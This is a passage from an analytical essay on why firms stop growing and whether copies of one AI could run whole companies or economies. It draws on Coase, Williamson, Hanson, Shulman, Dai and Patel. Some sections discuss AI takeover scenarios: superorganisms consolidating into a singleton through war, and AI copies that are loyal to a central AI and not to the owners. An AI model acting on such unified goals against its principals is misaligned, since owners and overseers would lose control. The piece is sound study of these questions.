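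Distance also causes delays that better software can't remove. A signal in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world. For an AI that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person, that would be like a person waiting about 17 minutes each way. Such an AI would have good reason to let distant parts of itself make many decisions on their own, even if they were exact copies with the same goals. They would remain under one authority but act more like a company's regional offices than one mind.

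Dividing ownership of AI agents wouldn't shorten the distance their messages travel, but it could change what the agents need to tell each other and what goes wrong when they do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares agents that share a workspace with agents that work for different people or organizations and keep private information. Some failures, such as losing a shared conversation history or repeating a step, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Others become worse, and some arise only because the agents serve different people or hide information from each other. A single owner could also avoid the lost histories and repeated steps by giving each agent its own records.

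## Incentives, ownership and why firms stop growing

Human organizations also lose money because their members want different things. An employee may prefer an easy afternoon to a finished report, and the head of a division may want a bigger budget than the division can use well. Economists base many explanations of firm size on conflicts like these. AI systems may not care about leisure, salaries or status, so it matters which explanations would still hold without selfish members.

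### Coase's rule

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker who moves between departments usually does so because someone told him to, not because the second department offered a better price. Economists had explained how prices coordinate production, but not why so much production happens inside firms, where managers give orders instead. Coase answered that a firm saves on transaction costs by replacing many separate contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

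Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His rule was that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as making that transaction on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it. Suppose the drug company spends $50,000 a year on searching, bargaining and checking for each service it buys from outside, such as freight, packaging or cleaning. If managing the first service in-house costs $10,000 a year, the second $20,000 and so on, the company breaks even on the fifth and should stop there.

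He suggested three reasons why organizing might get more expensive as a firm grows. Each extra transaction may be harder to manage than the last. Managers may make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. Finally, a large firm may have to pay more for some of what it needs, for example because able people would rather run their own small business than a department in someone else's. Only the last reason depends on what people want for themselves. The first two are close to control loss and the other coordination costs that affect even a loyal workforce.

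The rule is hard to test without knowing where the costs come from and how large they are. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), complained that whenever an arrangement looks inefficient, a defender of the theory can claim that the observer has overlooked a transaction cost. They also thought economists had said much more about the drawbacks of markets than about those of large firms.

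### Why a merged firm can't just leave its parts alone

Suppose the drug company buys the shipping line and tells its manager to carry on exactly as before. The merged company should then do as well as the two separate ones did. Head office can also step in when that would raise total profit, for instance by holding a ship for a late batch of medicine, so the merged company would never do worse than the separate ones and would sometimes do better. The same argument applies to each further purchase, until one company owns everything.

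Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, calls the first step replication and the second selective intervention. Since real companies don't grow like this, he concluded that at least one of the steps must fail. In this example, both steps would depend on four promises:

- The drug company promises that the freight division will keep its profits, after fair charges for overheads and equipment.
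- The freight manager promises to take good care of ships that now belong to the drug company.
- The drug company promises to give orders only when it expects them to produce a net gain.
- The drug company promises to report those gains honestly and share them as agreed.

Williamson's answer is that each side has reasons to break these promises and nobody can easily enforce them. If the freight manager finds a way to save $1 million a year, the drug company can raise the division's charge for ships by $1 million and keep the saving, because it controls the accounts. A manager who expects this has little reason to look for savings. The manager might also neglect the engines, which may not fail for years, and by then it may be impossible to prove who was at fault. Two separate companies could take a dispute like this to court, but a company usually has to settle disputes between its own divisions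 itself.

A merged company therefore relies more on salaries and supervision, and loses some of the effort an independent owner would make. *More on Selective Intervention* describes Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that tried a very flat, decentralized structure. Interventions from above made the structure difficult to sustain. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, does not accept Williamson's explanation and prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument that planning is difficult without market prices.

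A well-meaning owner wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, found that the main explanations all involve an owner who can still act after signing the contract and can't commit to leaving things alone. In one of his own models, a worker makes an effort partly to show that he is good at his job. A customer who sees only the results will think less of him if they are bad, but an owner who can observe him directly will know that he is good anyway, which gives the worker less reason to try. The owner could promise to ignore what it knows, but once the results were in, the worker would be happy for the owner to break that promise.

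This model's result holds even if the owner is perfectly kind, but it depends on the worker caring about his own prospects. An AI manager that wanted only the company's success would look for savings no matter who kept them and look after the ships without being promised a share of the profits. Replication would then be much easier than it is with people.

Some intervention problems would remain, because good intentions don't prevent mistakes. Milgrom and Roberts note that managers may interfere because they feel they are paid to manage, or because they wrongly believe they are helping. An overconfident AI at head office could do the same. Letting the divisions inspect the program that decides when head office steps in might help, as long as head office can't quietly change it afterwards. If that worked, a merged company could make believable promises about when it would step in, which human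 managers can't, and Williamson's limit on its size would be weaker.

### Lobbying for decisions

When a manager has the power to intervene, people try to influence how the manager uses it. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. They include the time employees spend lobbying, the bad decisions that result, and whatever the organization gives up to limit lobbying. Managers can't just refuse to listen, because the people with a stake in a decision often have information that would improve it.

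Suppose a company has bought 1,000 chips that would be equally useful in either of two divisions. Each division head still wants the chips and spends a week preparing a case for them. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that organizations should limit managers' discretion over decisions like this, which affect employees a lot and the organization very little. The company could, for example, give chips to each division in turn, so that neither head has a reason to lobby. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, shows that rigid rules can be worth having for this reason even when they would otherwise look inefficient. The drawback is that chips may go to one division when they would have been much more useful in the other.

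Some evidence suggests that these influence costs are higher inside firms. *Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination* compared trade between divisions of the same company with trade on outside markets. Managers responsible for their own division's profits haggled over changes to internal prices, which made renegotiation more expensive than in comparable outside markets. But the paper also treats the ability to carry out company-wide policies as an advantage of trading internally. It therefore supports the idea that firms have influence costs, but doesn't show that firms are usually better off buying from outsiders.

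Lobbying can arise whenever members care which decision the manager makes, even if they want nothing for themselves. If a company trained one AI to maximize the drug division's output and another to maximize the freight division's, each would have a reason to exaggerate its need for chips. The company could avoid this by rewarding both for the whole company's results, but each would then find it harder to learn which of its own actions had helped.

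### Shirking in teams

Rewarding people for a group's results causes a different problem. In Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), each member decides how hard to work, and others can see only the team's total output. The other main condition is that the members' pay must add up to exactly that output (Border's notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*).

Suppose each worker can make an effort that costs him 10 and adds 30 to the team's output. In a team of two that shares everything equally, he gets back 15, so he makes the effort. In a team of ten he gets back only 3, so he doesn't. If all ten worked, each would receive 30 and be 20 better off after subtracting the cost of his effort. But a worker who slacked off while the other nine worked would get 27 without any effort, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. With these numbers, the problem arises in any team of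 four or more, because each worker then gets back less than 10 from his own effort.

Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring total pay to equal output. Each of the ten workers could get 30 if the team produces 300, and nothing if it produces less. Anyone who slacks off then saves 10 and loses 30. The workers would struggle to impose this rule on themselves, because after a shortfall they would have 270 and would want to share it. An outside owner can keep the money instead. Holmstrom argues that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate therefore have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

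With these numbers, the solution gives the owner nothing when everyone works and 270 when one person doesn't, so the owner has a reason to bribe someone to slack off. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when the workers dislike risk. He also analyzed a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the result is poor. Among contracts that pay out exactly what the team earned, this one produces the best outcome in the widest range of cases.

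Shirking is therefore a better explanation of why equal partnerships tend to stay small than of why large companies with owners stop growing. It also depends more on selfishness than the other problems do. A worker shirks because he values his own time more than his share of what the team would gain. AIs don't need leisure, but an AI with a private project might prefer to spend computing time on it. A company can reduce this risk by recording everything its AIs do, whereas it can't record people's thoughts. The records may still not show how much each AI contributed to a joint result.

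### Hold-up and the case for merging

Separate ownership causes incentive problems too. Suppose an AI supplier could spend 60 on training a model to plan the drug company's deliveries. The model would be worth 100 to the drug company and nothing to anyone else, so training it would create a net gain of 40. But once the supplier has spent the 60, the drug company can insist on renegotiating the price, because the supplier can't sell the model elsewhere. If they split the 100 evenly, the supplier gets 50 and loses 10. A supplier that expects this won't train the model.

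Economists call this hold-up, using a partner's sunk investment to force better terms. Initial competition between suppliers doesn't necessarily prevent it. Williamson explains that many suppliers may bid for a contract, but once the winner has made a specialized investment, each side has few good alternatives to the other.

They could try to agree on a price of 80 in advance, which would leave each side 20 better off. That works if the contract describes the model well enough for a court to tell whether the supplier has delivered it. Milgrom and Roberts list reasons why contracts often fail to do this. The parties can't foresee everything, and planning for everything they can foresee may cost too much. Language is ambiguous, and a court can't enforce terms that depend on facts it can't check.

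The drug company could also pay some of the training cost up front. If it pays 30 and the two later split the 100, each again gains 20. Milgrom and Roberts prove that a series of short-term deals can lead to the same investments as a perfect long-term contract if bargaining costs nothing and the parties can agree on what each will do now. The second condition matters here because if the drug company can't tell whether any training took place, the supplier can do nothing and keep the 30, which is more than the 20 it would gain by doing the work.

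Bargaining can also fail. Milgrom and Roberts discuss a game in which two people each demand part of a dollar and get nothing if their demands add up to more than a dollar. If both demand the whole dollar, neither can do better by asking for less, so they may end up with nothing. If the two are a buyer and a seller, adding a second seller almost eliminates this problem, because the buyer can deal with whichever seller asks for less.

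Firms sometimes avoid haggling without merging. In 1980, De Beers sold more than 80 per cent of the world's diamonds through an organization that offered each customer a box of stones at a fixed price. Customers could inspect the box but couldn't negotiate, and De Beers stopped inviting those who refused to buy. Milgrom and Roberts argue that this saved both sides from spending time valuing every stone just to get a better deal. The arrangement also gave De Beers some of the authority that an employer has over employees who are free to quit.

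Merging is more useful when assets are worth little apart. In Crémer's example, a pipeline connects an oil well in the desert to a refinery. Neither is much use without the other, so it makes sense for one company to own both. A well on the coast can send its oil by boat to many refineries, so there is less reason for one company to own both the well and a refinery.

### What the seller of a firm stops doing

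If the drug company buys the AI supplier, it can spend 60 on training and keep the full 100. However, the supplier's founder may have less reason to do other useful work. Suppose she has an idea for the supplier's other customers that would bring in 50, and developing it would take effort she values at 20. As the owner, she would keep the 50 and develop the idea. After the merger, the drug company can decide what happens to the supplier's models and keep most of the income. If she expects to receive less than 20, she won't develop the idea.

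| Arrangement | Net gain from training | Net gain from the founder's idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Drug company owns both | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A contract that covers everything | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Merging is slightly better in this case. If the idea brought in 70 instead of 50, its net gain would be 50, and staying separate would be better.

Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) builds a theory of firms on this trade-off. It defines owning something as having the right to make every decision about it that a contract doesn't cover. When the drug company buys that right, the founder loses it, and both sides' incentives change. One firm should therefore buy another when the extra control improves the buyer's management by more than losing control harms the seller's. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* compares these rights to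 any other good, which is sometimes most useful when one person holds it and sometimes better divided among several.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to employees. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest of the firm, whereas an outside customer unhappy with that worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A merger therefore changes whom each employee needs to please. If the drug company owned the supplier, a programmer there might put more work into the delivery model and less into things that only the founder valued.

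Hart and Holmstrom (2002) report in *Theory of firm scope* the criticism that the theory describes owner-run firms better than large companies. The chief executives of two merging large companies often own little of either, so they have little ownership to lose. Milgrom and Roberts add that the theory explains little about law firms, consultancies and software developers, whose most important assets are the working relationships among their staff. AI companies might fit the theory better because they can own both the chips and the model weights, whereas a law firm can't own its lawyers' knowledge.

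Suppose an AI runs the supplier in place of the founder and doesn't care who receives the income from its ideas. It would develop the idea for the drug company as readily as for its previous owner. The merger would then produce the full 70, and the loss that Grossman and Hart identified would disappear.

Hold-up wouldn't disappear so easily. A supplier's AI that worked loyally for its shareholders would still refuse to lose 10 on training, and the drug company's AI would still push for a low price, because the two AIs would serve different owners. Loyal AIs therefore weaken the case against merging more than the case for it. If the two AIs shared all their goals, they would train the model no matter how their companies split the 100, and this reason for merging would disappear too.

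Holmstrom's *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999) gives another reason why one firm shouldn't control all trade. The right to leave is valuable because it gives people an incentive to work well and makes it harder for those in charge to abuse their power. If a single company owned everything, a founder couldn't take her idea elsewhere. Both benefits depend largely on people having conflicting interests, but being able to leave can also help when those in charge are only mistaken. If a central AI wrongly believed a new drug wouldn't work, an independent company could test it anyway, even if both wanted the same thing for patients.

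### How large firms actually get

Firms vary widely in size. If they all faced the same costs of growing, most would probably be close to one best size. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, found that the chance of an American firm being larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. For example, if 1,000 firms had about 1,000 employees, roughly 100 would have about 10,000. According to Science News, he used 1997 data on about 5.5 million companies and measured size by the number of employees.

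Later work disputes the exact formula. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf*, a working paper based on confidential US Census Bureau data, found that other distributions fit better, even among the largest firms. But it agrees that firm sizes vary enormously. Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, notes that even a "typical" firm is hard to define. Limits on growth must therefore differ greatly between firms, or many firms are far from their best size. A model with a single best team size, such as 25, can't describe the whole economy.

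Large firms have also become more important over time. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, collected a century of data on American businesses and found a persistent rise in the share of production that belonged to the largest. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Chicago Booth's *Recessions May Be Surprisingly Good for Your Health* gives these figures from their research for companies ranked by assets:

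| Companies | Share of assets in the 1930s | Recent share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 70% | 90% |
| Top 0.1% | 47% | 88% |

The increase appears in sales as well as assets. The American Economic Association reports that the top 1 per cent of firms increased their share of sales by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018.

These numbers are still far from one firm owning everything. If there are about 5.5 million companies, as in Axtell's data, even the top 0.1 per cent is about 5,500 firms. Firms do stop growing, but the size at which they stop has risen for a century.

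Technology may be part of the reason. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Kwon and colleagues found that the timing and size of the increase in an industry closely matched its investment in research and information technology. This could mean that technology lets firms grow larger, that large firms can more easily pay for research and computers, or both.

A larger firm doesn't necessarily do more of its work itself. The economist Richard Langlois points out that companies like Intel and Microsoft bought much more from other firms than older industrial giants did. IBM moved from the older model to the newer one by giving up many stages of production. A company can therefore grow by selling far more of one thing while buying nearly everything else from suppliers.

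The figures don't show which of the costs stops a particular firm from growing. Some firms stop because they run out of customers or because competition authorities block a merger, which has little to do with how well managers can run a larger company. The figures also come from companies that employ people, so they reflect limits caused partly by shirking and lobbying, which might not occur in some AI workforces.

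## Copies with shared goals: em clans, superorganisms and economies run by one AI

A company loses money when its employees' goals differ from its own. Much of that loss might disappear if the workers were all copies of one loyal mind. Hanson and Shulman both analyzed this case for ems, which are software copies of human brains, but disagreed about how large a group of loyal copies would grow. Wei Dai, who writes about AI strategy, later extended the argument to AI in general and concluded that copies of a single AI might be the most efficient way to run an entire economy.

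### Hanson's em economy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined an emulated contract lawyer who learns that someone will pay to make a copy of her. The copy would own nothing and would have to find its own job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. If wages are high enough, she agrees even when the copy has to borrow money to buy its own computer.

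Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a computer that can run an em rents for $20,000, and one lawyer would be content with $5,000 on top of that rent. Investors can then keep making copies of her until wages fall to $25,000. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers than before. Hanson concluded that copies of one em could make up a large fraction of the profession. The copies' lack of variety would be a handicap in creative work, but being standardized might make it easier for them to build a reputation.

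Hanson thought some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly, and that an em with a million copies might try especially hard to be different from them. If every copy could make more copies, wages would soon fall too low to repay whoever trained the original, so he thought some families might centralize decisions about copying.

He also didn't expect ems to seize everyone else's property just because they could. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they would have to wonder who would be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised letting ems live, work and borrow alongside everyone else.

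*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes the resulting society in much more detail. All the copies of one human form a clan, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families. Each clan borrows money, accepts legal liability and bargains over pay as a unit. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start work at the beginning of the day and retire or end by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but most of what they learn on the job is lost.

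Hanson expects em firms to be larger and better managed than today's, with bigger market shares. A firm can employ many clans, each of which can also have members in many other firms. Clans buy stakes in firms partly so that the clan and the firm will trust each other.

Loyalty to a clan can also conflict with loyalty to an employer. Hanson expects nepotism within clans to be a worse problem than nepotism within families is now. He also thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. So although ems would spend less on disputes with their own copies, their employers might have to spend more on keeping those copies from favouring each other.

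### How Shulman gets from copies to a superorganism

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour something much more unified than a clan. His argument starts from the fact that people work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An owner could save an em's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for every short job. Deleting the copy afterwards would free the computer for another fresh one. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer task, the em could first learn the background, and the owner could then save its state again and start the copies from there.

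Training would also improve, because an owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, keep the copies that did best, and start the next round from them. Some of the methods might work only on that mind, which would give its copies a growing advantage over other ems.

The same procedure could produce loyalty. Copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, so the owner can learn about all of them by studying a few. Shulman suggested studying them with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Even if a copy passes, its motives might still change after a year of new experiences, so the group would delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a new one from the tested state.

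For this to work, the copies have to accept deletion. Shulman thought some people already hold views that would allow them to accept it. In a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening. Others might regard it as death but accept it as a soldier does, because other copies would carry on with what they cared about.

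The survey concerns a person's successor, but an em would have to feel the same way about copies that had lived separate lives alongside it. Shulman's argument doesn't need most people to agree, though, because owners can start with the few who do. Hanson predicted much the same in 1994, writing that evolution would favour ems who saw the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adds that AI minds might live much like slaves and that selection might favour those that like living that way.

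Competition then spreads the arrangement. Suppose that renting a computer for an em costs $100 a day, and that an ordinary em can do at most $100 worth of work on it in that time. If a member of a superorganism can do $110 worth, superorganisms can bid the rent above $100, and ordinary ems who live on their wages can no longer afford to run. A small advantage is enough because wages are already close to the rent. Ems who own their computers would last longer.

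A country could ban superorganisms, but its economy might then fall behind. Shulman also thought a country of superorganisms would be more willing to go to war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, ems who care about their own survival would see a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would treat the loss as temporary, because it could replace its members once it had built new computers with what it captured.

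Shulman thought that two superorganisms that distrusted each other could still agree, without a war, to limit dangerous technology. They could enforce the agreement with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Each could raise the alarm independently, and their messages would be public and short enough to make hidden codes difficult. Regular resets would make each side less afraid that an inspector would take its secrets back to the other. With enough members, such a treaty could become a singleton. The superorganisms might want this because competition could otherwise force them to make risky changes to their own minds.

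### What Hanson thought shared values would cost

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that Shulman was treating values as a small file that a large mind could store once and use everywhere. Values may instead be mixed up with everything else a mind knows. If one copy spends ten years planning freight and another spends them testing drugs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the changes in values could take a lot of work.

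Hanson also noted that a single brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and a team has more unified values than a nation. Groups that compete successfully often demand a lot of loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less on a large one. Because genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to work in loyal teams, Hanson suspected that making ems even more loyal would weaken something else, such as their mental agility.

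He thought property, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wanted from loyalty. An em could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for a computer. The ems would have to accept such a deal peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a group. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, so applying those rights between copies of the same em would add little to the cost.

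Shulman's resets partly answer the first objection, because nobody has to detect a change of values in a copy that lasts only a day. But an em that is reset every day can't build on what it learns. If it kept its memories and became 0.1 per cent more productive each working day, it would be about 2.7 times as productive after a thousand days. The owner could let one em learn for a thousand days, test its loyalty and make it the new original, but the group would still lose whatever the others might have learned, unless there were a good way to merge their adaptations.

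Contracts seem adequate for ordinary work. An em that has agreed to stop running at five o'clock may regret it at four, but whoever controls the computer can switch it off. Contracts are much less useful when courts can't easily enforce them. A selfish copy with an hour to live might sell its employer's secrets or help a pirate copy it illegally. A loyal copy wouldn't, and Shulman counted freedom from piracy as one of a superorganism's main advantages. Contracts are also much less useful in war, because a court can't make soldiers risk their lives for a country that no longer exists.

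Hanson's strongest objection is that even if the benefits of sharing values outweigh the drawbacks, groups that share them "should be a bit larger than they are now", which is far from a single group that covers the world. Shulman's argument about wages has the same limitation. It suggests that superorganisms will replace ordinary ems, but a thousand rival superorganisms could do that as well as one. He has to add a war or an inspection treaty to explain how many superorganisms would become one.

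By 2016, short-lived copies were a normal part of the em economy Hanson described. He therefore accepted much of the way of working Shulman had described, but still expected its users to remain separate clans that signed contracts with separate firms.

### Dai's case for one AI running everything

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) makes an argument that doesn't depend on human brains. Many industries get more efficient as companies grow, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai thinks most of that cost comes from differences in values. If every worker were a copy of one AGI trying to do what the chief executive wants, the company would no longer have to watch for shirking, pay workers to be honest or discount what they say because they might be lobbying.

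The copies only need to serve the same principal, the person or organization whose wishes an agent is supposed to carry out. They don't need to care about each other or be willing to die for the group. Dai also thinks a group of AGIs could grow larger than a group of ems. The best em lawyer and the best em engineer may come from different people with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could learn law and engineering separately and "probably" stay loyal. Hanson questioned the same assumption, because learning law might also change what a copy cares about.

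Dai could see no reason, considering output alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries might anticipate this, nationalize all their industries and put a single AGI in charge, possibly one that obeys a supreme leader. Other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind.

This wouldn't necessarily create a singleton, since ten countries that did it would have ten AGIs. Rohin Shah, who discussed the post with Dai before summarizing it for a newsletter, agreed that military competition would push countries to centralize. But he asked what would remove a country that was merely less efficient, since a poorer country doesn't vanish the way a bankrupt company does. Dai answered that such a country would gradually lose resources and bargaining power until its views hardly mattered. He also acknowledged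 that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and that they too had theoretical arguments.

Bostrom had already made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out. He wrote that the parts of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. The system might therefore avoid some of the bureaucracy and conflicts of interest that make large organizations inefficient. Dai went further, arguing that almost all internal coordination costs would disappear.

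Bostrom also thought loyal parts would make an AI project better at keeping secrets, because rivals would find no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe. Better secrecy could matter more than efficiency. For example, if a project's capability doubles every four months, keeping its followers eight months behind instead of four would make it four times as capable as they are instead of twice.

### Two monopolies that would do better as one

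One of Dai's examples involves monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only maker of a vaccine ingredient, and the drug company is the only maker of the vaccine. Neither has any production costs, each dose needs one unit of the ingredient, and the price at which the drug company can sell Q doses is

P = 100 − Q

If one company owned both businesses, it would choose Q to maximize (100 − Q) × Q. It would sell 50 doses at a price of 50, for a profit of 2,500.

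If the companies are instead separate and the ingredient maker charges w per unit, the drug company's profit is (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is highest when it makes (100 − w) ÷ 2 doses. The ingredient maker knows this, so it chooses w to maximize w × (100 − w) ÷ 2, and charges 50. The drug company then makes only 25 doses and sells them at 75. Each company has added its own markup without counting the sales the other loses as a result.

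| Arrangement | Price | Doses | Ingredient maker's profit | Drug company's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with a charge per unit | 75 | 25 | 1,250 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Merged | 50 | 50 | – | – | 2,500 |
| Separate, with free supply for a fixed fee of 1,500 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

A merger adds 625 to profits and benefits customers by lowering the price. But the companies can get the same result without merging, by changing their contract. If the drug company pays a fixed fee and gets the ingredient at its production cost, here zero, it has no reason to make fewer than 50 doses. Any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 leaves both companies better off than they were with a per-unit charge.

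The contract is harder to agree on if only the drug company knows how many people want the vaccine. It could claim that the price it can get is only 80 − Q. If that were true, it would pay at most 1,200 for the free supply, less than the 1,250 the ingredient maker can earn by charging per unit in the real market. The ingredient maker gives up money if it believes the claim, and there may be no deal if it suspects a lie and holds out for more. Dai's argument applies best here, because two copies with the same principal could tell each other the truth. Separate companies would need some way to prove their claims, such as opening their sales records.

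The merged company is also still a monopoly. Customers get 1,250 more in value from its 50 doses than they pay for them, so the total benefit, including profit, is 3,750. At a price of zero, customers would take 100 doses and the total benefit would be 5,000. Dai wrote that all such inefficiencies would go away if a single AGI controlled the whole economy. That would be true only if the AGI charged what things cost to make, because an AGI that maximized its owner's profits would keep the price at 50.

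### Whether anything besides values limits coordination

In his reply to Shulman, Hanson wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other factors matter. Dai found this puzzling and asked Hanson what the other factors were. In 2019, Dai reported that he had received no answer and couldn't find a list of them anywhere.

Shah said that when he worked at large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand, not that he disagreed with it. Loyal AIs could have the same difficulty.

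Dai, crediting Hanson, answered that a very large company could let each division operate like a separate business, while a chief executive looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. For instance, the ingredient maker and the drug company could carry on as before, except that the ingredient maker would supply the drug company at cost. This is close to Williamson's selective intervention, which should be easier with loyal AIs than with people. If it worked, communication costs alone wouldn't stop one AI from running everything.

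Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would lose a way of finding out which divisions were badly run. Dai pointed out that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. Shah agreed, but added that if a division had become the only one of its kind, the company would have nothing to replace it with. He guessed that this problem was small, and became more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than other coordination problems do. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, mainly because of Hanson's remark.

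If all the divisions run on copies of the same AI, the problem may be larger than Shah guessed. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good drug. The chance that ten companies all reject it is one in ten billion if they use unrelated AIs that make independent mistakes, but still 10 per cent if they use copies that make the same mistakes. AIs from rival developers would fall somewhere in between, because the developers use similar data and methods. An owner could run several different AIs to get a second opinion, but would lose some of the trust that comes from using identical copies.

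### Whether people would see it coming

Matthew Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually. He notes that today's AIs can't merge with each other, and he doesn't expect this to change automatically once they are smarter than people. He thinks humans will probably hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. If so, nobody has to work out in advance how people could resist a group of AIs that coordinates perfectly.

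Gradual improvement can still lead to a fairly sudden change in who owns what. In the example of the twelve coders and writers, a small rise in the coordination score made one firm better than two. If many industries reached a similar threshold at about the same time, years of little change could end in a wave of mergers. People would still have some warning, because companies have to negotiate mergers and authorities can block them.

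Barnett's argument is more convincing for AIs from different developers than for copies. AIs from different developers would have to learn to check each other's promises, which could take years of slow progress. Copies already share the original's values, and a company can start a million of them as soon as it has enough chips. Their coordination could improve suddenly if a developer found a reliable way to make one AI loyal and then copied it.

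### The fully automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a company in which AIs do all the work, including the management. His example is Google, with about 200,000 employees and 30,000 middle managers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow everything they do. An AI version of him could replace every middle manager with a copy of itself, review every software change and answer every customer. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his description is roughly right.

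In Patel's version, the copies also learn. A central AI, which he calls mega-Sundar, repeatedly sends out specialized copies and absorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to its weights. This would overcome the main drawback of Shulman's resets, provided merging works well enough. Because good decisions at the top would be so valuable, Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for the central AI alone.

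He also borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't copy themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people or the way they work together. An automated company could be copied, so the owner of one that was very good at making batteries could start a hundred similar companies in other industries. The owner could keep them all or sell most of them, so copying a company makes the economy more uniform without necessarily bringing it under one authority.

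Patel then asks why such a company would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needed. Following Coase's reasoning, he expects firms to become much larger, since exact copies can communicate so easily. But he doesn't think one "gigafirm" is inevitable. A company needs some outside measure of whether its internal plans are working, and in a market that measure is profit and loss. If the freight division charges $500 for a trip and outside carriers charge $400, head office knows something is wrong. A company that had bought every carrier would have to work out the right price for itself, and its errors could grow for years before anyone noticed.

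This is a good reason to keep some competitors, but two or three enormous firms could be enough to show each other what freight ought to cost. Patel adds that better AI may let firms grow larger before their plans stop reflecting market conditions.

He also warns that one conflict of interest could get worse, because the AIs in charge would know everything about the company while its shareholders would know almost nothing. Dai's argument assumes that every copy faithfully serves one principal. If the copies are loyal to a central AI that is not loyal to the owners, the company will still be well coordinated but will not serve its owners.

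In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea that AI will become one giant mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to stay plural and social, as it did in earlier evolutionary transitions. Shulman drew a different conclusion from the same kind of history, in which cells sacrifice themselves for the body and ants for the colony. Even if intelligence stays plural, many minds can work under one authority, as in Patel's imagined Google, which has tens of thousands of AI managers and a single chief executive.

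### How copies of today's models behave

Companies already use language models much as Shulman proposed to use ems. Each new conversation normally starts from the same saved weights, whatever happened in earlier ones, and people can end it without the model's consent. Copies can still behave differently if they keep notes from earlier work, receive different instructions or go through further training.

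Copies with different principals don't necessarily act as one party. In Anthropic's experiment with trading agents, copies of one Claude model haggled with each other on behalf of different employees. This fits Dai's argument, which requires copies to share a principal as well as weights. The experiment also resembles Hanson's em economy, in which members of one clan work for many employers. One copy was pleased to sell to another Claude, which may be a very mild example of the nepotism Hanson expected.

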